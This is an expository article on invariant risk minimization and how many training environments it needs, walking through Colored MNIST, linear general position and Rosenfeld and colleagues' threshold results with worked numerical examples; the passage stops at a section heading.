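# Does invariant risk minimization fail unless its training environments cover the possible ones?

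## Learning from several environments and what IRM asks for

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that its predictions rest on patterns that hold in every source rather than on patterns that vary between them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common failure, in which a model predicts well on data resembling its training set and badly on anything else. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski argued in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that IRM often does not work, and that in the general, non-linear case it fails unless the training sources approximately cover the range of sources the model may later encounter.

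### Environments and the two kinds of feature

In the standard thought experiment, someone trains a neural network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error but misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it has learned to identify cows by their green background. Nothing in the pooled photographs shows that this rule is wrong, since it works for nearly all of them.

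A record of where the photographs came from can show which links are stable. Suppose that 80% of the cows from one country stand on grass, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Ordinary practice discards this information by shuffling all the examples together. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers.

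An *environment*, then, is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. It might be a country, a hospital or a period of time. The risk Rᵉ(f) of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the pooled data from all the training environments. That is a sensible thing to do if future data will come from the same blend. IRM has a more demanding target, the worst-case risk:

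R_OOD(f) = the maximum of Rᵉ(f) over all possible environments e

OOD stands for "out of distribution". The maximum is over every possible environment, including hypothetical ones, so it depends on which environments count as possible. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the data come from a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its causes plus noise. Any environment produced by altering these equations counts as possible, so long as no variable ends up causing itself, the average label given its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in the label stays within a finite range.

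Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same idea concrete with two groups of hidden features that jointly produce each input. *Invariant features*, of dimension d_c, have the same relation to the label in every possible environment. *Environmental features*, of dimension d_e, have a relation to the label that can change between environments. In the photographs, the animal's shape is an invariant feature and the background is an environmental one. Much of the literature calls environmental features "spurious", but Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because a feature that the label causes is genuinely related to it, even if the strength of that relation varies.

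IRM is meant to find the *optimal invariant predictor*, which makes the best use of the invariant features and uses nothing else. It is usually not the most accurate predictor within any one training environment, because the background carries information about the animal there, but it has an advantage when the background changes.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues work through the difficulty with three variables:

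X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

So X₁, the invariant feature, causes Y, and Y causes X₂, the environmental feature. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ by least squares, using data from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. With unlimited data, the three possible regressions give the following results.

| Y regressed on | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
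|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. The reason the others change is easiest to see in the last row. Once X₁ is known, the only unknown part of Y is its noise term. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals that noise term plus further noise of variance 1, so the best guess at the noise term is σ²/(σ² + 1) times the difference. This fraction changes between environments because σ² does.

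The error column shows why ordinary training goes wrong. X₂ is almost a copy of Y, so any method that minimizes only training error will rely on it. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. In an environment with σ² = 0.1, that predictor has a mean squared error of about 0.88, against 0.1 for the rule that predicts Y by X₁ alone. An environment may also set X₂ to a million whatever Y is, and the ERM predictor then puts Y near 937,500. Because X₂ can be arbitrarily large, the rule Ŷ = X₁ is the only one with finite worst-case risk.

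Several older methods also miss this rule. Minimizing the largest training risk instead of the average is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the same risks, so X₂ keeps its large weight. Methods that look for features with the same distribution in every environment reject X₁, because its variance doubles from the first environment to the second. Invariant causal prediction, the direct predecessor of IRM, looks for variables that give prediction errors the same distribution in every environment, but here the error distribution changes too. The best coefficient on X₁ stays the same across environments, and IRM uses this invariance as its criterion.

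### The constraint and its practical version

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A *featurizer* Φ maps the input to features, and a classifier w maps the features to a prediction (the name "classifier" is used for regression as well). The problem is then:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min over w′ of Rᵉ(w′∘Φ), for every training environment e.

Among all featurizers for which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment, IRM chooses the featurizer and classifier with the lowest total training loss. In the regression above, a featurizer that passes on only X₁ satisfies the constraint, because the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. One that passes on X₂, alone or with X₁, violates it. A featurizer that always outputs zero also satisfies the constraint in this example, and only its high training loss rules it out.

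For the squared and cross-entropy losses, with no restriction on w, the constraint means that the average label among inputs with the same feature value must be the same across training environments. This applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment.

Solving the problem as stated is hard, since each constraint contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a practical version, IRMv1. Doubling the features and halving the classifier leaves the predictor unchanged, and this freedom lets them fix the classifier at the number 1 and have Φ output the prediction directly. The constraint becomes a penalty:

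minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The penalty measures whether rescaling all the predictions by a factor slightly different from 1 would lower the loss in a given environment. If it would, the fixed classifier is not optimal there. The distance between w and each environment's own best classifier would be a more obvious measure, but in the three-variable example it jumps abruptly at the desired solution. The weight λ sets the balance between predictive power on the training data and invariance. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and increasing λ tightens the constraint.

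With half the squared error as the loss, the penalty is zero when the average of (Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X) is zero in every training environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses this form throughout. For the ERM predictor from the regression, the average is +0.29 in the environment with σ² = 10, where its predictions are slightly too large, and −0.29 in the one with σ² = 20, where they are slightly too small. These averages cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM selects this predictor. IRMv1 squares each average before adding them, so they don't cancel.

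The same formula shows that two environments are enough in this small problem. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, write s = a + b. The condition for a zero penalty is

σ²·[s(s − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0.

This equation has to hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, which is possible only if the bracket and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. Choosing a = 0 always predicts zero and has twice the loss of a = 1, which leaves Ŷ = X₁.

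A finite λ only approximates this. Summed over the two environments, the loss is 0.94 for the ERM predictor and 15 for Ŷ = X₁, while the squared derivatives for the ERM predictor add up to only 0.17. The objective is therefore lower for Ŷ = X₁ than for the ERM predictor only when λ is above about 82. At that λ, a compromise such as 0.46X₁ + 0.7X₂ scores about 7, well below both. Larger values of λ push the weight on X₂ towards zero, but no finite λ makes it exactly zero.

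### The Colored MNIST experiment

The best-known evidence for IRM in its first years came from a task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST. They labelled each digit by whether it was in the range 0–4 or 5–9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, adding noise so that colour and label disagreed 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

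Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but much worse in the test environment. A model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time because of the flipped labels, but it achieves this in every environment. ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM, in its IRMv1 form, reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only grey images, and therefore unable to use colour, scored 73.0% in the test.

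The result is real, but it depends heavily on tuning and initial weights. *Fishr* (2021), which introduced a competing method, reports that the original settings came from a search over 50 random configurations, which selected a λ of about 91,000 after a warm-up of 190 steps. Kamath and colleagues point out that this search chose settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment, which is unavailable in a real application. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) held out each of the three environments in turn. IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when both were tuned on the training environments alone, compared with 70.2% and 58.5% when they were tuned on the held-out environment. In Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou's *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), IRMv1 reached 54.0% from random initial weights and 68.9% from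 weights already trained with ERM. The two training environments evidently contain enough information to show that colour is unreliable, but IRMv1 needed help from the test data to use it.

IRM and IRMv1 also differ in a way that tuning cannot fix. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, digit class and colour. With the original percentages, IRM and the scalar-classifier version that IRMv1 approximates both find the predictor that uses only the digit. They find different predictors when label noise is 10% and colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a test environment where colour disagrees 90% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the scalar version, which relies on colour even more than ERM does. Adding more environments in which colour disagrees less than 28% of the time does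 not change this result. So IRMv1 can fail for reasons unrelated to a shortage of environments, and such failures should be distinguished from those that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe.

### From the environments seen to the rest

Despite these disappointments, Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still presented IRM as the formal statement of what it means to learn an invariant rule, while granting that the evidence of its superiority over ERM was limited. The formal statement leaves open the step from the training environments to all the others, because the target is the maximum risk over every possible environment, while the constraint covers only the environments in the training data.

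Arjovsky and colleagues divide the step in two. First, a predictor that has low error on the training environments and is invariant across all possible ones also has low error across all possible ones. They consider this half easy. The hard half is whether invariance across the training environments implies invariance across the rest, which it does not always do. If the training environments are identical, IRM has no variation to detect and reduces to ERM, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. If they differ in the wrong respects, an environmental feature can still pass for an invariant one. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses this danger. For example, if photographs from two countries differ in camera and weather but show the same share of cows on grass, grass can pass for an invariant feature.

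No set of training environments can be enough if "possible" has no limits, since one could always add an environment unrelated to the others. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models whose training environments meet a condition they named linear general position, and reported that they could not find a counterpart for non-linear models. When does the invariance that IRM enforces on its training environments also hold in unseen ones?

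## The original diversity condition

Invariance carries over from the training environments to unseen ones only if the training environments differ in ways that expose the environmental features. Splitting a single dataset into random halves doesn't provide this difference, because both halves follow the same distribution. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved for a linear model with Gaussian features that if the label's link to the environmental features is the same in every environment, as it is in random halves, the invariant features can't be identified from any amount of data.

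Splitting the data by a recorded variable produces different distributions, but it can destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find. In Colored MNIST, a digit from 5 to 9 carries the matching label 75% of the time in both training environments. If the pooled images were split by colour instead, these digits would carry the matching label 94% of the time in the colour that usually accompanies that label and 35% of the time in the other colour. The digit's shape would then look like an unstable guide to the label. Because colour depends on the label, selecting images by colour also selects them by label. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) shows that the invariance survives a split on any variable that the label does not directly or indirectly influence, such as one that precedes it in time.

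They also showed that adding environments can only shrink the set of candidate solutions. A single environment rules nothing out, since every regression is trivially stable. How far the set shrinks depends on what changes between environments. Patel (2026) separates two requirements for methods that select variables in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*. Environments must change the label's relation to its effects, or an effect can be mistaken for a cause. They must also shift each of the label's causes, or a set of variables that omits a cause can still look invariant.

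### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the need for diversity into a precise condition for data of this form:

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε

X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ contains the invariant features and Z₂ the environmental ones. The weights γ are the same in every environment, and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z₁. Z₂ may depend on Z₁ and ε in any way, and this dependence may change between environments. The learner receives Z₁ and Z₂ only through the input X, a list of d numbers that a fixed matrix S produces by mixing them. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. The three-variable regression is a special case with no mixing, in which Z₁ is X₁ and Z₂ is X₂.

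The featurizer Φ is also linear. Its rank r is the number of independent combinations of the d inputs that it passes on. The condition uses two averages from each training environment e:

- Mᵉ, the average of XXᵀ, is a d × d matrix that records how the inputs vary together.
- kᵉ, the average of Xε, is a list of d numbers that records how the inputs vary with the noise in the label. It differs from zero only because of the environmental features.

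E training environments lie in *linear general position of degree r* if

E > d − r + d/r

and if, for every non-zero vector x of length d, the E vectors Mᵉx − kᵉ span more than d − r dimensions.

Suppose the input has 100 dimensions. A featurizer of rank 10 needs more than 100 − 10 + 10 = 100 environments, and one of rank 50 needs more than 100 − 50 + 2 = 52. If the 100 dimensions consist only of invariant and environmental features, the first case corresponds to 10 invariant and 90 environmental features, and the second to 50 of each. Higher ranks need fewer environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues found encouraging because a featurizer of higher rank discards less information.

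### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem in "Invariant Risk Minimization" states that when the training environments are in linear general position of degree r, a featurizer of rank r satisfies IRM's constraint on those environments if and only if it gives a predictor that is invariant across all possible environments.

The proof is short. Let v be the weights that a predictor places on the inputs, and v* the weights of the optimal invariant predictor, so that v*·X = γ·Z₁. The prediction error is then

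v·X − Y = (v − v*)·X − ε.

Multiplying the error by the inputs and averaging over environment e gives Mᵉ(v − v*) − kᵉ, which is the vector in the condition with x = v − v*. Under squared loss, a classifier is optimal on top of Φ exactly when the average product of the features and the error is zero, so Φ must map the vectors from all E environments to zero. But a featurizer of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero. If v differed from v*, the condition would make the vectors span more than d − r dimensions, so v must equal v*.

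The guarantee holds however far an unseen environment lies from the training ones, because v* gives the environmental features no weight. It also covers more cases than the earlier theorem for invariant causal prediction, which required Gaussian data, a linear causal model of the observed variables and particular kinds of intervention.

### Counting degrees of freedom

Intuitively, each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a linear predictor v satisfies IRM's constraint, for some choice of featurizer, exactly when v is orthogonal to the gradient of every environment's risk at v. Each environment therefore adds one equation in the d entries of v. With squared loss, the solutions to one equation form the (d − 1)-dimensional surface of an ellipsoid, and each further environment normally lowers the dimension of the intersection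 by one.

The three-variable regression has two unknowns, so the ellipsoids are ellipses. The ellipses for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 each pass through zero and the weights of all three regressions in their own environment. They meet only at the two solutions already found, zero and Ŷ = X₁, whereas one environment alone would leave a curve of candidates. Adding environments also narrows the candidates when a method selects whole features. In an example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), with two environments, the invariant set could be either the first feature alone or both features, and a third environment leaves only the first feature.

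The required number includes the term d/r because the condition must hold for every x at once. For a single x, d − r + 1 environments could supply enough vectors, but the d entries of x can be adjusted to make the vectors span too few dimensions. Each environment beyond the first d − r removes r of the d degrees of freedom in choosing x. No choice of x works once r·(E − d + r) exceeds d, which rearranges to E > d − r + d/r.

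Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, given enough environments and any values of kᵉ, the sets of matrices Mᵉ that break the condition have measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore break it with probability zero. But real environments do not vary in every possible way, and if they differ in only a few respects, their matrices may still break the condition.

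The three-variable regression shows this. With d = 2 and r = 1, the condition requires at least four environments, and no number of environments that differ only in σ² can satisfy it. For the predictor aX₁, the vector in the condition is σ²·(a − 1, a − 2), which points in the same direction for every σ². Yet IRM found Ŷ = X₁ from two such environments. The theorem guarantees that *every* featurizer of rank r that satisfies the constraint leads to the optimal invariant predictor, but IRM only needs the one with the lowest training loss to do so. Here, a featurizer that outputs 2X₁ − X₂ also satisfies the constraint, because this output is uncorrelated with Y in both environments. The best classifier on top of it always predicts zero, so its training loss is too high for IRM to select it.

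### The authors' own reservations

Arjovsky and colleagues called their result pessimistic because the required number of environments grows with the size of the featurizer. They said two environments were often enough in practice, and their Colored MNIST experiment used two. They also extended the three-variable regression to ten dimensions for each of X₁ and X₂. With d = 20 and r = 10, the theorem would require at least 13 environments, but they used three. They tested eight versions, some with mixed inputs or a hidden common cause. IRMv1 came closer to the correct weights than ERM in all eight, and in most its errors were smaller by orders of magnitude.

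The algebra of the small regression explains how so few environments can be enough. If σ² scales all the variation in the data except the noise in X₂, the earlier argument holds in any number of dimensions, and two different values of σ² force every weight on X₂ to zero. A single change in the noise alters the label's relation to all the environmental features at once, and no combination of those features cancels the change. Environments that each changed these relations in a different direction would not have this advantage.

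Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that two environments are enough when the average label given the features can match in both only if the featurizer has isolated the invariant features. Arjovsky (2021) later proved this in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. In these problems, a binary label has one hidden discrete cause and one hidden binary effect, and the input can be any invertible function of the cause and the effect. The probability that the effect disagrees with the label differs between the two environments. For almost every pair of such probabilities, a featurizer, even a non-linear one, must discard the effect to give an invariant predictor in both environments. The result is narrow because it covers only one environmental feature with two values. It also requires the average label to match at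 every feature value, which is a stronger condition than a zero penalty in IRMv1.

For non-linear featurizers in general, the original paper only expressed the hope that each environment would again remove a degree of freedom, without a non-linear version of general position to support it. Arjovsky's thesis partially extends the result to these featurizers. If the featurizers under consideration have q adjustable parameters and output p features, more than q/p environments are enough, provided that a non-linear form of general position holds. For a network with a million parameters and 100 output features, this means more than 10,000 environments. Arjovsky described the theorem as "mostly illustrative" because no one had yet proved that its assumption holds for almost all environments.

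### Objections to the theorem

Rosenfeld and colleagues criticized the theorem even for linear models, because nothing ties the rank r to IRM's objective. The theorem starts from a featurizer of known rank, whereas IRM minimizes training loss, and no result establishes what rank its solution will have. The number of environments required depends heavily on r. IRMv1's featurizer outputs a single number, so its rank is one, and with 100 input dimensions the theorem would require at least 200 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues partly addressed this problem by noting that the same predictor can often be written with a featurizer of higher rank, and the theorem can then use that rank. But the training loss does not favour predictors for which this is possible.

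Rosenfeld and colleagues also objected that the required number of environments grows with the raw dimension of the input. An image may have hundreds of thousands of pixel values but depend on far fewer hidden features. A useful featurizer then has low rank, and the theorem requires roughly as many environments as there are pixel values. In a linear model, no number of environments is enough when d is much larger than d_c + d_e. The inputs occupy a subspace of only d_c + d_e dimensions, and all the vectors in the condition lie in that subspace, so they cannot span the more than d − r dimensions that the condition requires.

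A simple remedy for linear mixtures is to describe each input by its coordinates within the subspace, so that d = d_c + d_e. A featurizer that keeps exactly the invariant features has rank d_c, and the theorem then requires more than d_e + 1 + d_e/d_c environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues give this figure without the 1. The number is still large when there are many environmental features. The remedy is also of little use for photographs, because their pixels are not a linear mixture of shape and background.

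Their remaining objection is that the theorem gives no lower bound on the number of environments needed. It gives a sufficient number but does not show that IRM fails with fewer, and IRM succeeds with fewer in the three-variable regression. A researcher with too few environments for the theorem therefore cannot tell from it whether IRM will succeed or fail. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave a lower bound for their own linear classification model, in which the threshold depends only on d_e.

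## How many environments the linear case needs

In the linear classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more training environments than there are environmental features. They proved that this number is enough and that, with fewer, a non-invariant predictor scores better on IRM's objective than the invariant one. Each result also assumes something about how the environments differ, and small cases worked by hand show that these assumptions matter as much as the number of environments.

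### The Gaussian model

Each example begins with a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the hidden features follow independent Gaussian distributions:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²·I)

N(m, v·I) denotes a Gaussian with mean m and the same variance v in every direction. The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² of the invariant features z_c are the same in every environment, and so is η. The mean μ_e (a list of d_e numbers) and variance σ_e² of the environmental features z_e can take any values in a new environment. In the photographs, one entry of μ_e might measure how strongly a green background goes with the label "cow" in a given country, with a negative value meaning that the link is reversed.

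The learner receives x = f(z_c, z_e) and knows which environment each example came from. In the linear case, f is a linear map that loses no information, so applying a linear featurizer to x gives Az_c + Bz_e, a linear function of the hidden features. The featurizer ignores the environmental features exactly when B = 0. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment and an exact solution of the IRM problem, so any failure comes from the environments rather than from small samples or poor optimization.

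The label comes first in this recipe, but the model is compatible with either direction of causation. The same data could arise if z_c came first and determined the probability of each label by a fixed logistic regression.

One formula is enough for all the calculations below. If a feature t has mean y·m and variance s², the log-odds of y = +1 given t are

log(η/(1 − η)) + (2m/s²)·t.

The best classifier therefore multiplies the feature by 2m/s². A single feature satisfies IRM's constraint when m/s² is the same in every training environment. When the classes are equally common, the best classifier has accuracy F(m/s), where F is the standard normal distribution function.

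### The threshold theorem

The first of the theorem's two parts assumes that E > d_e and that the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions. Under these assumptions, every linear featurizer that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier has B = 0. The optimal invariant predictor has the lowest risk among these candidates, so IRM selects it.

Suppose instead that E ≤ d_e and that the environmental means are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then some featurizer that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM will rely on environmental features.

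Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the second part by constructing such a featurizer. It keeps all of z_c and adds one combination of environmental features, p·z_e, where the direction p satisfies

p·μ_e = σ_e²·μ̃

in every training environment, with the same number μ̃ each time. These are E linear equations in the d_e entries of p, and they always have a solution when the means are linearly independent. The added feature has the same ratio of mean to variance everywhere, so the coefficient 2μ̃ is optimal in every training environment. The resulting predictor has all the information that the optimal invariant predictor has, and some more besides. That is why its training risk is lower.

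When E is well below d_e, the featurizer can pass on further environmental directions whose best coefficient is zero in every training environment. In total, the matrix B can have rank d_e + 1 − E. With ten environmental features, one training environment leaves all ten directions available, while ten environments leave only one direction. Each added environment removes one degree of freedom, which is the loss Arjovsky and colleagues had in mind.

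With 10 invariant features (d_c) and 90 environmental features (d_e), the threshold is 91 environments, against 101 for their theorem. Even the lower threshold is demanding. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expected the number of environments, E, to be smaller than even d_c, which they expected to be far smaller than d_e. In the talk presenting the paper, they said that E > d_e "seems unachievable in practice".

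### Two environments and two environmental features

The failure is easy to check with small numbers. Suppose the classes are equally common, all the variances are 1, and the data have one invariant feature, with μ_c = 1, and two environmental features. The environmental features' means are (3, 1) in one training environment and (1, 3) in the other.

Taken separately, both environmental features are visibly unstable. The best coefficients on them are 6 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 6 in the other. Their sum is stable, however, because it has mean 4y and variance 2 in both. In the notation above, p = (1, 1)/√2, and p·z_e has mean 2.83y and variance 1 in both environments. A featurizer that outputs z_c and p·z_e satisfies IRM's constraint, with coefficients 2 and 5.66. Written in terms of the original features, the predictor computes the score

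2z_c + 4z_e1 + 4z_e2

and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The score has mean 18y and standard deviation 6, so the accuracy is F(3), or 99.9%, in both training environments. The optimal invariant predictor achieves F(1), or 84%. IRM therefore chooses the predictor that uses the environmental features.

If the environmental means reverse to (−3, −1) or (−1, −3), the score has mean −14y and the accuracy falls to 1%. Smaller changes can also make the predictor do worse than the invariant one. This happens whenever the two entries of the environmental mean add up to less than 1. In training they add up to 4.

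ERM produces the same predictor here. Swapping the two environmental features swaps the two environments and leaves the pooled data unchanged, so the best linear predictor gives both features the same weight. The best predictor with equal weights is the one above. IRM's constraint therefore doesn't change the predictor, even though the two environments differ considerably.

Whether a third environment helps depends on its means. If they are (2, 2), the sum of the two features again has mean 4y, and IRM still allows the bad predictor even though E = 3 is now greater than d_e = 2. If they are (1, 1), the sum has mean 2y, so the best coefficient on p·z_e is 2.83 in that environment and 5.66 in the other two. No other direction has the same mean in all three environments either, since 3p₁ + p₂ = p₁ + 3p₂ = p₁ + p₂ only if p₁ and p₂ are both zero. IRM then finds the optimal invariant predictor.

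### What the environments must span

A short calculation turns the example into a general rule. Suppose that a predictor computes a score a·z_c + b·z_e, leaving aside the constant log(η/(1 − η)). If its classifier is optimal on top of its featurizer, then rescaling the score cannot improve it. By the formula for the best coefficient, the variance of the score must then be twice its mean for the positive class:

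σ_c²|a|² + σ_e²|b|² = 2(a·μ_c + b·μ_e).

This equation must hold in every training environment. Conversely, if it does, a featurizer that outputs only the score satisfies IRM's constraint. The non-zero linear predictors that IRM allows are therefore exactly those that satisfy the equation in every training environment.

When the environmental variances are equal, the only term that can change between environments is b·μ_e. The weights b must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between any two environmental means. If these differences span all d_e dimensions, b must be zero and IRM succeeds. Spanning them takes at least d_e + 1 environments, and each one after the first must add a new direction of difference. The environment at (2, 2) added none because it lies halfway between the other two.

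If the differences do not span the space, the solution depends on the affine hull of the means, which is the set of all weighted sums of the means whose weights add up to one. Some weights may be negative. The affine hull of two points is a line, and that of three points not on one line is a plane. Let m be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. IRM gives the invariant features their optimal weights and the environmental features the weights 2m/σ_e². In the first example, the hull is the line through (3, 1) and (1, 3), its nearest point to the origin is (2, 2), and the environmental weights are (4, 4).

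The table shows this rule applied to several sets of training environments, with the other values unchanged. The last column gives the accuracy in environments with the opposite means.

| Environmental means in training | Weights on z_c, z_e1 and z_e2 | Training accuracy | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (1, 3) | 2, 4, 4 | 99.9% | 1% |
| (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) | 2, 4, 4 | 99.9% | 1% |
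| (3, 1), (1, 3), (1, 1) | 2, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% |
| (3, 1), (−1, 1) | 2, 0, 2 | 92% | 50% |
| (3, 1), (1.5, 0.5) | 2, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% |

When the two environments have means (3, 1) and (−1, 1), IRM drops the environmental feature whose mean varies and keeps the one whose mean is constant. It succeeds when the means are (3, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), although the theorem appears to require three environments. The line through these two means passes through the origin, so any direction in which they agree carries no information about the label. The theorem assumes linear independence, which excludes this case.

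The exception holds for any number of environmental features. If two environments differ in one factor that strengthens or weakens all the environmental correlations together, IRM needs only those two, much as in the ten-dimensional regressions of Arjovsky and colleagues. This might happen if animals leave their usual habitat more often in one country than in another, which would weaken every background cue at once. Means drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never fit this pattern, but environments with a common cause of variation might nearly fit it.

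### Coverage in the linear case

The affine hull also determines where the bad predictor keeps working. If a new environment has the same variance and its mean is an affine combination of the training means, b·μ_e has the same value as in training, so the classifier is still optimal and equally accurate. After training on (3, 1) and (1, 3), IRM's predictor would still be right 99.9% of the time in an environment with mean (10, −6), because these entries also add up to 4. That environment is far from both training environments, and its second feature has the opposite relationship to the label.

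In the linear case with equal variances, coverage means that the affine hull of the training means contains the means of all future environments. The training environments must vary in every direction in which the future ones may vary, but they don't have to resemble them. When future means can lie anywhere, this takes d_e + 1 training environments. When future means are confined to a line, two training environments with different means on that line are enough, even if there are a thousand environmental features. The predictor will use some of those features, but only in combinations that don't change between environments.

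The count d_e depends on how many independent directions the environmental correlations could vary in, which can be far fewer than the background details in an image. A combination of features whose relation to the label is the same in every possible environment is invariant by definition, whatever it depicts, so it does not add to d_e.

Other linear models lead to a similar rule. Zhou and colleagues studied a regression model in which each environmental feature is a multiple of the label plus noise of fixed variance, and only the multiples change between environments. For almost all parameter values, the invariant features are identifiable if the differences between the environments' lists of multiples span the environmental space, which again takes d_e + 1 environments. They also showed that when the differences barely span the space, some direction varies very little, and the amount of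 data needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the differences. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which introduced a method related to IRM, gives the same threshold of more than d_e environments in general linear position, without assuming binary labels or Gaussian noise.

The exact number depends on details of the model. Here the two classes have opposite means, so each environment contributes one new vector instead of two. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that this symmetry raises the number of environments their own method needs from about d_e/2 + 1 to d_e + 1.

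### Unequal variances can require one more environment

The non-degeneracy conditions of Rosenfeld and colleagues concern both the means and the variances. For the means, no environment's mean may be an affine combination of the others. For the variances, one writes the mean of an environment as a linear combination of the other means, with coefficients αᵢ, and forms the ratio

(σ_e² − Σ αᵢσᵢ²) / (1 − Σ αᵢ).

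This ratio must differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this a lax requirement that almost every set of environments meets.

No set of d_e + 1 environments meets this requirement, however. If the condition on the means holds, the means obey only one linear relation, Σ cᵢμᵢ = 0, up to rescaling. Solving this relation for any of the means and substituting the coefficients gives the same ratio, Σ cᵢσᵢ² / Σ cᵢ. The proof therefore does not cover d_e + 1 environments, the smallest number that suffices according to the theorem.

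A case with one invariant and one environmental feature shows that the gap is real. Let z_c have mean y and variance 1. Let z_e have mean y and variance 1 in one training environment, and mean 2y and variance 4 in the other. The number of environments is d_e + 1 = 2. For the feature z_c + b·z_e, the best coefficients in the two environments are

2(1 + b)/(1 + b²) and 2(1 + 2b)/(1 + 4b²).

They are equal when b(2b² + 3b − 1) = 0. One solution is b = 0, which uses the invariant feature alone. Another is b = (√17 − 3)/4, or about 0.281, for which both coefficients are about 2.374. This second predictor is right 89% of the time in one training environment and 91% in the other, while the optimal invariant predictor is right 84% of the time in both. Its logistic loss is also lower in both, so it does better on IRM's objective. When the environmental means reverse, its accuracies fall to 76% and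 65%.

The extra candidate arises because, when variances differ, the general equation depends on σ_e² as well as on μ_e. The equation is linear in the two together, so the variance acts as one more coordinate and each environment is a point in d_e + 1 dimensions. Affinely spanning that space takes d_e + 2 points. If the environments do span it, the equation can hold for all of them only if b = 0. In the small case, the bad predictor satisfies the constraint in every environment whose variance equals three times its mean minus 2, such as one with mean 3y and variance 7. A third environment that is not on this line rules out the bad predictor.

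Invariant risk minimization succeeds on some sets of d_e + 1 environments with unequal variances. If the second environment above had mean −y instead of 2y, no predictor with b ≠ 0 would satisfy the constraint, and two environments would be enough. But a guarantee for almost all parameter values requires d_e + 2 environments.

Equal variances also break the condition on the ratio, which then equals the common variance. Yet the direct calculation shows that d_e + 1 non-redundant environments are always enough in that case. That many such environments can be too few only when the variances are unequal, but *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives IRM's threshold as d_e + 1 and lists unequal variances among IRM's requirements. The correction is negligible when d_e is large, but it matters in problems with one environmental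 feature and two training environments, a common design for demonstrations of IRM.

### Predictors that use environmental features alone

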